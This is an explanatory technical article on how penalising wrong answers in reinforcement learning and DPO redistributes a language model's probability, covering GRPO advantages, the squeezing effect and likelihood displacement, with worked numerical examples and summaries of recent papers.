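# Negative-sample gradients in reinforcement learning for language models, and what anchoring to a reference model prevents

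## What is a negative-sample gradient?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The negative-sample gradient is the part of this adjustment that comes from the low-scoring answers. Researchers disagree about its value. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that discarding it made training more stable. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that discarding it lowered average performance, even though the gradient was holding down the probability of some correct answers.

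### From logits to answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit z, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training algorithms use the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per token. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, called the policy in reinforcement learning.

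Because the softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, one token's probability can't change without changing others. *STARE* (2026) gives the derivative: a small rise in the logit of token v raises p(v) at the rate p(v)(1 − p(v)) and lowers every other p(u) at the rate p(u)p(v). For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the second token's logit by 0.1 reduces its probability by about 0.021. The most likely token gains about 0.018 and the least likely gains about 0.003.

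### Rewards and the REINFORCE update

When a program can check an answer, it can also supply the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for this. For a math problem, the checker extracts the final number from the model's text and compares it with the known solution. A match gets a fixed reward, which is 1 in the examples below, and anything else gets zero. The checker gives one reward for the whole answer, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long, and does not score the individual steps.

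REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, converts such a reward into a parameter update. In the notation of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), slightly simplified, it is

Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the step size, r for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and b for the baseline, a reward level that the algorithm subtracts. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The difference r − b is called the advantage. A positive advantage moves the parameters along the gradient, which makes the answer more likely, while a negative advantage moves them the opposite way. An answer with a negative advantage is a negative sample, and its contribution to the update is the negative-sample gradient.

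### Eight answers to one question

Most of the recent work uses some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier systems usually trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and used that prediction as the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

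Take a group of eight answers, two of them correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. (These figures divide the squared deviations by eight. Software that divides by seven gets +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

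The positive and negative weights balance. Two correct answers at 0.75 make 1.5, and six wrong answers at 0.25 also make 1.5. This holds for any split, since deviations from a mean always sum to zero, but the weight on each single answer varies a great deal:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Raw advantage, correct | Raw advantage, wrong | After division, correct | After division, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
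| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

So a single mistake on an easy question gets a much larger penalty than each of seven mistakes on a hard question. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls the two totals the positive and negative gradient mass, and treats the balance between them as tunable. Equal masses can still have unequal effects, because gradients differ in magnitude and direction from answer to answer. Failed answers are also often longer, which gives them more token terms in versions of GRPO that sum over tokens. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a failed solution with nine sound steps and one mistake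 has all ten steps pushed down with equal weight.

### The baseline decides which samples are negative

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change the gradient on average, even though it turns a reward of zero into a penalty. This holds when the answers are on-policy, meaning that the current policy wrote them, and the baseline does not depend on the answer it is applied to. The baseline's expected contribution is b times Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y), summed over all possible answers y. Since π ∇ log π equals ∇π, that sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

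With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 gives wrong answers no weight, so there are no negative samples. A baseline of 1 gives correct answers no weight, so the whole update consists of penalties. With a baseline of 0.25, both correct and wrong answers contribute. All three baselines give the same expected gradient, but the update varies more from batch to batch with some than with others. Subtracting a baseline near the mean reward is usually done to reduce this noise.

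GRPO departs from the identity in two ways. First, its group mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated. In a group of eight, this shrinks the expected raw update to 7/8 of its proper size but doesn't change its direction. Computing the baseline from only the other seven answers avoids the shrinkage. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This matters more, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, omit the division for this reason.

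This narrows the dispute over negative samples. If wrong answers do special harm or special good, the cause has to be something the identity leaves out, such as the small number of samples in a real batch, answers sampled from an older policy, deliberately unequal weighting of the two masses, or how the optimiser rescales each step.

### Old answers, importance ratios and clipping

Generating answers requires a lot of compute, so training programs commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step changes the policy, the remaining steps use off-policy answers, meaning answers generated by a slightly older policy. Answers can also be off-policy when one set of machines generates text while another set trains.

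The standard correction is to multiply each term of the update by the importance ratio ρ, which is the probability of a token (or a whole answer) under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. This weights old samples by how often the current policy would produce them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this correction the baseline no longer cancels, so it affects which policy training moves toward.

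Ratios can drift far from 1, and then the updates become destructive. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a limit, which GRPO inherited. Their method, PPO, maximises the smaller of two quantities:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where A is the advantage and the clip function confines ρ to a band around 1. They suggest ε = 0.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, training with this clip averaged 0.82. Training without any clip or penalty averaged −0.39.

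For a negative sample the formula works as follows. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. The penalty pushes it down as usual until its probability falls below 0.08, where ρ drops under 0.8. There the objective goes flat, the gradient from that token vanishes, and the batch has no further incentive to suppress it. On the other side there is no such cut-off. If the token has meanwhile become more likely, say 0.15, then ρ is 1.5 and the penalty applies at one and a half times its normal weight. (Positive samples get the mirror image: the push upwards stops once ρ exceeds 1.2.)

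The limit applies to each batch separately. The next batch comes from the updated policy, which resets ρ to 1, so a token penalised to the limit in ten successive batches would fall in probability from 0.10 to about 0.011. Clipping also removes only the token's own gradient, so updates for other tokens can lower its probability further because they change the same parameters.

### The reference model and the usual measurements

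The old policy in the importance ratio is easy to confuse with the reference model, but the old policy changes every batch or so. The reference model is a stored copy, usually from before reinforcement learning began, and it normally stays fixed so that the training program can compare the policy with it throughout the run.

The usual comparison is a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), from the objective. The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly and grows as the policy moves away. The best policy under the penalty is the reference distribution reweighted towards high rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many later training programs for reasoning models switch the penalty off entirely. This is partly why what the penalty prevented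 has become a practical question.

The experiments often measure entropy and pass rates. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the next-token probabilities, is near zero when the policy almost always picks the same token and high when it spreads its choices widely. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for a question with solve rate p. At the solve rate of 0.25 in the example above, pass@8 is about 90%. A model can gain on pass@1 while losing on pass@k if it becomes reliable on questions it could already solve but stops finding the occasional solution to hard ones.

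### Earlier ways of pushing text down

Penalising bad text is older than RLVR. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) used it to reduce repetition. At each position, the method adds a loss of −log(1 − p(c)) for every unwanted token c. These can simply be the tokens that already occur earlier in the text, as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) shows that this loss pushes down the unwanted token's logit in proportion to p(c), so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely. The REINFORCE push is proportional to 1 − p(c), so it grows stronger. For a token with a probability of 1%, the REINFORCE push is 0.99 and the unlikelihood push is 0.01, before any weighting. On-policy training rarely samples such a token, which makes the two roughly equal on average.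 But a stored wrong answer can be reused however unlikely it has become, so REINFORCE can keep applying the larger push.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people (or another judge) preferred one to the other. Its gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order relative to a reference model. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate, an early sign that lowering the probability of text needs some restraint.

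In all these methods, lowering an answer's probability, unlike raising it, does not specify where the probability should go. Decugis and colleagues write that it "frees mass with no target". Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 398. The penalty makes 398 less likely but contains no term for 408, the correct product. Unless a correct sample in the same group supplies that term, the softmax and the shared parameters determine where the probability goes. It may go to 408 or to another wrong number. It may also concentrate on whichever token was already the most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect. The same parameter change also alters the model's answers to questions outside the batch.

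## Where does the probability go when a wrong token is pushed down?

For a single token, the softmax formula determines where the lost probability goes, depending on how likely the token was before the update. If it was clearly the most likely token, all the others gain probability. If it was unlikely, the most likely token may be the only one to gain, and much of its gain can come from other tokens that were not penalised.

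### One penalty, four tokens

The REINFORCE update follows the gradient of log p(s), where s is the sampled token. Raising the logit of s increases log p(s) at the rate 1 − p(s). Raising the logit of any other token v decreases it at the rate p(v). A step of size η with advantage A therefore changes the logits by

Δz(s) = ηA(1 − p(s)), and Δz(v) = −ηA p(v) for every other token v.

When A is negative, the logit of s falls and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The earlier three-token calculation lowered one logit and left the rest alone, so the other tokens kept their relative shares. (*SPS* (2026) derives a sharpening effect from this simpler update, but the sharpening actually needs the unequal rises in the other logits.)

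*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) offers an intuition for why penalizing one token raises the logits of others. A token also becomes less likely when the sum that the softmax divides by grows. Because the exponential function is steepest at high values, a small rise in the largest logit adds more to that sum than the same rise in any other. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the corresponding result for RLVR, that the most likely alternative gets the largest logit increase. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a remedy for this "rich-get-richer" pattern.

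Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the step size is 1 (far larger than in real training) and the advantage is −1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.93 |
| After penalising token 4 | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.79 |
| After penalising token 1 | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 | 1.01 |

Penalising token 4 lowers its probability by only 0.008, but token 1 gains 0.083. The other 0.075 comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the update did not penalise. If token 2 was the correct continuation, the model is now less likely to produce it. By contrast, penalising token 1 raises the probability of all three alternatives and flattens the distribution.

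### Peak tokens and valley tokens

A token's logit can rise while its probability falls, because probability depends on how a logit moves relative to the others. For a small step, a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average weights each token by its probability. Substituting the logit changes above gives the formula that YSS and colleagues use for every token i other than s:

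Δp(i) ≈ ηA p(i) (C − p(s) − p(i)), where C = Σ p(j)², summed over all tokens.

With a negative advantage, token i gains probability when p(i) is greater than C − p(s), where C is 0.4582 in the example. Penalizing token 4 gives a threshold of 0.4482, which only token 1 exceeds. Penalizing token 1 makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains probability. When token 4 is penalized, the formula predicts a rise of 0.091 for token 1. The actual rise is 0.083, which is fairly close for such a large step.

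YSS and colleagues call s a "peak" token if p(s) is at least C, which is also the average probability of a token drawn from the policy, and a "valley" token otherwise. A valley token can still be fairly likely, as token 2 is with a probability of 0.30. Penalising it would raise token 1 from 0.60 to about 0.81 and lower the other two tokens.

To first order, penalising a valley token lowers entropy, while penalising a peak token usually raises it. Rewards have the reverse effect. If token 4 turned out to be right, reinforcing it would also raise tokens 2 and 3 slightly, at the expense of token 1. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly separates the entropy change into the signed advantage and a quantity that depends only on the sampled token and the distribution. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) derives a first-order formula of the same form for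 on-policy distillation, in which a student model trains on its own text with feedback from a teacher model, so the redistribution isn't specific to rewards from a checker.

YSS and colleagues found far fewer valley tokens than peak tokens in samples from three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, working on math problems. The valley tokens tended to occur where the model was uncertain and many continuations were plausible. Training with either kind of penalty alone eventually led to collapse, but the two kinds caused collapse in opposite directions.

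### Why penalties both sharpen and flatten

Some papers describe negative samples as sharpening the distribution, and others describe them as flattening it. Part of this disagreement disappears once we specify which token is penalized, and part depends on which tokens the measurement includes.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that a single negative step on the logits never increases the entropy among the tokens it didn't penalise, even when the penalised token is the most likely one. Before the penalty on token 1, the other three tokens divided their combined probability 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%. Afterwards the split is about 78.9%, 19.2% and 2.0%. The full distribution is flatter because its peak has dropped, but the distribution over the other three tokens is slightly sharper.

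The two effects can also occur in sequence. If the same penalty is applied to token 1 three times in a row, the probabilities of tokens 1 to 4 become about 0.074, 0.833, 0.085 and 0.007. Entropy rises from 0.93 to 1.01 after the first step, then falls to 0.92 after the second and 0.59 after the third. After two steps token 1 has become a valley token, so the third penalty moves probability mostly to token 2, which is now the most likely token. Repeating a penalty that at first corrects a confident mistake can therefore make the model confident in its second choice, whether or not that choice is good.

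Yeo and colleagues tested whether wrong answers still contain useful alternatives at the uncertain points. They used 20 moderately difficult math problems for each of two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. In each wrong answer, they picked 32-token stretches of high entropy (uncertain) and low entropy (confident), then had the model continue 64 times from just before each stretch. For the 4B model, 16.3% of continuations from the uncertain stretches reached the correct answer, compared with 7.0% from the confident ones. For the 8B model, the figures were 15.9% and 3.2%. A strong penalty at an uncertain point therefore risks suppressing continuations that can still reach the correct answer.

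Their training method shifts the penalty for a wrong answer towards the tokens the model was confident about. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller model averaged 20.2% with this method and 12.5% with ordinary GRPO. But the method also gives more weight to uncertain tokens in correct answers, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the shifted penalty alone.

### The squeezing effect

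Ren and Sutherland (2025) named the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They analysed a softmax classifier in which training changes only the last layer and the input features stay fixed. They proved that a negative step of any size on one label lowers that label's probability and raises the probability of the most likely other label.

Ren and Sutherland describe three trends in how the remaining labels change. Likely labels tend to gain probability while unlikely ones lose it, and this effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised label was already improbable. The threshold C − p(s) gives a simple explanation. A more peaked distribution raises the threshold by making C larger, and a less likely penalised label raises it by making p(s) smaller, so in both cases fewer labels exceed it.

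They illustrated this with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of around 0.02, the probability removed from the penalised class spread evenly over the rest. They then penalised class 11, the most likely class in a distribution where classes 5 to 11 were all fairly likely. Most of the lost probability went to classes 6, 9 and 10. When they instead penalised class 42, which had a probability of only about 0.00001, the probability of class 11 rose sharply and that of every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes. Language models typically choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given position.

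### Tracking the missing probability during DPO

DPO is a good setting in which to look for squeezing, because it often lowers the probability of stored answers that the current model would rarely write. Researchers had already noticed that long DPO training makes even the preferred answers less likely, although the loss is meant to favour them.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words. The probabilities of all these responses fell during DPO, but those of the rejected answers fell faster than those of the preferred answers, so the gap between the two widened.

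To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data). For comparison, ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers had raised their log-probability from −130 to −90. The rise to −63 is good evidence that the next-token distributions became more peaked. It doesn't show that one particular answer gained the probability, because the most likely token at a position can change during training and the recorded tokens may not form coherent text.

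In the same experiments, longer supervised training before DPO led to faster declines during DPO. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a more peaked starting distribution in which the rejected answers have lower probability, as their analysis predicts.

They also tried a counterintuitive remedy, which was to train the model to produce the rejected answers first. The supervised stage used both answers from each pair, and DPO then proceeded as usual. This moves the rejected answers out of the low-probability region before the penalties start. In a test with Qwen1.5-1.8B, two language models compared its responses with those from the standard procedure on up to 1,000 test questions:

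| DPO epochs | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. It was better at all three later checkpoints, though one judge's ratings showed only a small advantage at two of them. The most likely tokens also gained less probability than under the standard procedure, and the probability of other responses fell more slowly. The comparison excluded degenerate responses, which both models sometimes produced, so it probably understates the practical harm from squeezing for whichever model produced more of them. Ren and Sutherland report that degenerate responses were less common with their remedy.

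### What one token and one step leave out

DPO and GRPO combine penalties with rewards, which changes where the probability goes. Ren shows that the squeezing term cancels when a positive and a negative update of equal strength apply to different tokens in the same context. The positive update lowers every logit v by ηp(v) and the negative update raises it by the same amount, so the only net changes are a rise in the rewarded token's logit and an equal fall in the penalised token's logit.

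The cancellation usually ends soon after the two answers diverge. Suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time, and one sampled answer begins 408 and another begins 398. At the first digit, both updates apply to the same distribution, so the squeezing terms can cancel. At the second digit, one update applies to the distribution after a 4 and the other to the distribution after a 3. In GRPO, the advantages of a group sum to zero, so the terms cancel at the first token if all answers get equal weight per token. At later tokens, they cancel only to the extent that correct and wrong answers share the preceding text.

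To see how updates accumulate, Ren built a tiny model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it, and trained it on uniformly random sequences, so there was no correct pattern to learn. With rewarded sequences alone, the distributions became flatter, because the updates raised many different tokens. With equal numbers of rewarded and penalised sequences, the distributions became more peaked. This shows that pairing rewarded sequences with penalised ones doesn't always remove squeezing, but uniformly random sequences are very unlike text that a trained model has sampled itself.

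A long answer can be improbable even when every token in it is probable. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00004, yet every token is a peak token. An answer's total probability therefore doesn't determine whether penalising it will sharpen or flatten the individual next-token distributions.

The simple model also gives each context its own logits, whereas a language model's contexts share parameters. Ren's analysis suggests that squeezing in one context can spread to another, and that how much it spreads depends on how similar the model's internal gradients are for the two. A correct answer that resembles a wrong one can therefore lose probability when the wrong one is pushed down, even if softmax redistribution at a single position would have raised it.

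### Later attempts to limit squeezing

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes squeezing in terms of the curvature of the loss. In normal training, each step shrinks the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. Reversing the sign of the step makes the gap grow fastest in those directions. The paper demonstrates this with three classes, training on class 0 for ten epochs and then penalising class 1. Class 2 lost probability along with class 1, and only class 0 gained.

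Their remedy computes the gradient with the output layer shifted slightly in a direction chosen to slow this growth. In DPO runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of preferred answers, slowed the fall in probability of rejected ones, and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, instead weaken the penalty once a rejected answer has become improbable. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

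g = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(s − τ))),

where s measures how likely the answer's tokens are, τ is a threshold and α controls how abruptly the gate closes. One version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities for s, with τ = 0.10 and α = 50. An answer with s = 0.20 then keeps about 99% of its weight, one at the threshold keeps half, and one with s near zero keeps about 0.7%. The other version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which can detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary answer. With its default settings, this gate never falls below about 44%.

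On Pythia-410M, with a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average log-probabilities changed as follows. The margin is the gap between preferred and rejected answers:

| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised training on both answers, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
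| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
| Cal-DPO, no gate | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy reduced the damage to unrelated answers by about a quarter here but did not help the preferred ones. Gating helped both, but it does more than remove harmful penalties. DPO makes smaller updates as the margin grows, and the gate slows the growth of the margin used in this calculation, so the preferred answer keeps getting a strong upward push for longer. Cal-DPO, which trains the model towards a fixed reward target instead of an ever larger margin, achieved similar results without identifying valleys. The results support limiting how far DPO pushes rejected answers down, but they don't establish that penalties on improbable tokens caused all of the original decline.

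Gating also improved the responses somewhat. Two language-model judges preferred the gated versions in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, depending on the model and method. Each rate is based on only 30 prompts, so the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from no improvement.

The size of the problem varied widely across models and datasets. On the same conversation data, ordinary DPO reduced the log-probability of preferred answers by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it raised LLaMA-7B's log-probability by 1.13. With gating, the log-probability rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are about the same size and both use a softmax, so something else must explain the difference, such as their starting distributions or how each model's parameters link one answer to another.

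## Why can penalising a wrong answer make correct answers less likely?

Right and wrong answers to a question usually share most of their text, and the model uses the same parameters for both, so penalising a wrong answer can easily make similar right answers less likely too. Training also raises the probability of right answers, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The result is called likelihood displacement when the correct or preferred answer ends up less likely than before, even though the training objective favours it.

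### The inner-product condition

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens in DPO. Let g₊ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g₋ that of the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋, so for a small step

change in log π(preferred) ≈ C ( ‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩ )

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C ( ⟨g₊, g₋⟩ − ‖g₋‖² ),

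where C is a positive number that includes the step size. The inner product ⟨g₊, g₋⟩ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. The preferred answer loses probability whenever the inner product exceeds ‖g₊‖².

For example, suppose ‖g₊‖² is 4, ‖g₋‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected answer's by −4, in units of C. The gap between them grows by 3, so the DPO loss improves even though both answers have become less likely. If the inner product were 2, the preferred answer's log-probability would rise by 2. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, which makes it more common for both log-probabilities to fall than for both to rise.

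*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain how penalising one token affects another. In the model's output layer, the inner product of two tokens' gradients is the product of two other inner products. One is between the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes from the text so far. The other is between the prediction errors, the gaps between the model's probabilities and the token that actually came next. If the same word follows two similar passages, both factors are positive, so penalising the word after one passage also lowers its probability after the other. If two different words follow the same passage, the second factor is usually negative, so penalising one word raises the other's probability.

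### Two solutions that differ only in the last step

Suppose two solutions to 17 × 24 both write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, but one adds these to get 408 and the other gets 398. Training on them as a DPO pair does little to make the correct answer less likely. The solutions are identical up to the sum, so the upward and downward pushes on that text cancel exactly. At the sum itself, penalising 398 makes 408 more likely. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for answers that differ only in their final token, assuming that only the output layer changes and that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidates.

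In GRPO the cancellation is often incomplete. In the earlier group of eight answers, each of the two correct ones has a raw advantage of +0.75 and each of the six wrong ones has −0.25. Suppose six of the eight begin with the steps above, and only one of those six ends in 408. The shared opening gets one push of +0.75 and five of −0.25, for a total of −0.5. The model becomes less likely to begin this correct solution, but more likely to finish it correctly once it has begun.

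Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove the general rule for a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally and takes one step per batch. The update treats each shared opening as if its reward were the average reward of the answers that begin with it. Here that average is 1/6, below the group's average of 1/4. Making the opening less likely makes sense if it really leads to the right answer less often than other openings do, but a group of eight is weak evidence of that. If the one correct answer with a different opening had been wrong, the net push on this opening would have been +0.25 instead of −0.5.

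Answer length also matters, because the original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. *DaGRPO* (2025) gives the net weight on text shared by a correct and a wrong answer as the sum of their advantages, each divided by the length of its answer. With advantages of +1 and −1, a correct answer of 200 tokens and a wrong one of 100 give 0.005 − 0.010 = −0.005, so the update makes the shared text less likely. But these net weights may not build up over training. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes them as small, with a sign that varies randomly from step to step.

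Shared text that comes after the difference is a more persistent problem, because it has a different context in each answer and the pushes no longer cancel. Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 0.95 after the correct step and 0.85 after the wrong one. The upward push on that word's logit is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the downward push is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the net push is downward. Yuan and colleagues show that under these conditions a longer shared ending lowers the preferred answer's probability more.

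Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements. When the two responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, the correct one became less likely, and its probability fell further with a longer continuation. The gradients for the two sentiment words opposed each other, while those for the identical words were closely aligned. However, the inner-product condition did not predict a fall in these runs. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose, so the condition explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts exactly when the effect begins.

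### Training for refusals and getting fewer of them

The term "likelihood displacement" comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). They measured the average log-probability of the preferred responses before and after training, and counted a fall as displacement if the training loss had improved. A fall can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses.

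In the simplest experiments, each run used one prompt and one-word responses. After DPO trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the model's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state and the token's vector. Suppose these vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". When DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", it moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which is (1, 1). The logit of "Never" falls by 3 and that of "No" falls by 1, while that of "Yes" rises by 3. The subtraction removes what the two negative words have in common, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes". The theorem of Yuan and colleagues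 for one-token answers rules this out only because it holds the hidden states fixed.

The refusal experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was the preferred one, and otherwise a reward model picked. DPO then trained each model on 85% of its prompts.

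On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the remaining prompts fell by similar amounts. This probably happened because both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, so most of the penalised responses were also refusals. The training data therefore contrasted refusing with complying much less often than its purpose suggests.

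Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states to find the responsible pairs. If H₊ is the sum of the hidden states over the preferred response and H₋ the sum over the rejected one, the score is ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖², which has the same form as the condition for gradients. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The probability of the preferred responses always fell more for subsets with higher scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden states, did not predict the fall.

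In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Filtering this heavily changes the amount of data as well as its kind. However, separate training runs on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals each reproduced the decline, which supports the view that similar pairs cause it. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the decline, but increased refusals less than filtering did.

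Later work has mostly refined this account. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several papers that attribute the decline to similarity between the preferred and rejected responses, although they measure similarity differently. It also notes that DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct, so probability lost by one correct response is less likely to move to another. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the decline to sharp drops in the probabilities of a few outlier tokens, which an average over whole responses can hide.

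*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead studies penalties for leaving the reference model that are built from a function f of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. To resist displacement, f must not have its minimum at a ratio below 1. A new loss that meets this requirement reduced displacement in experiments. The proof shows only that the requirement is necessary, and it concerns the best possible policy, not the path training takes.

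### Correct answers that fail to gain in GRPO

Deng and colleagues found that GRPO often has the same trouble that DPO has with stored pairs, even though GRPO samples fresh answers from the policy. They call it "lazy likelihood displacement" when correct answers lose probability or barely gain any after an update.

In one experiment, researchers had three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters write eight answers to each math question, and kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the original parameters, took a single GRPO step on that question and measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct answers. This separates the effect of a question's own wrong answers from the effects of other questions. The correct answers to many questions became less likely with DeepSeek-1.5B, and only slightly more likely with the two Qwen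 models.

Removing the negative samples from the update made the gains in the correct answers' likelihood several times larger for many of these questions. But for some questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it made the gains smaller.

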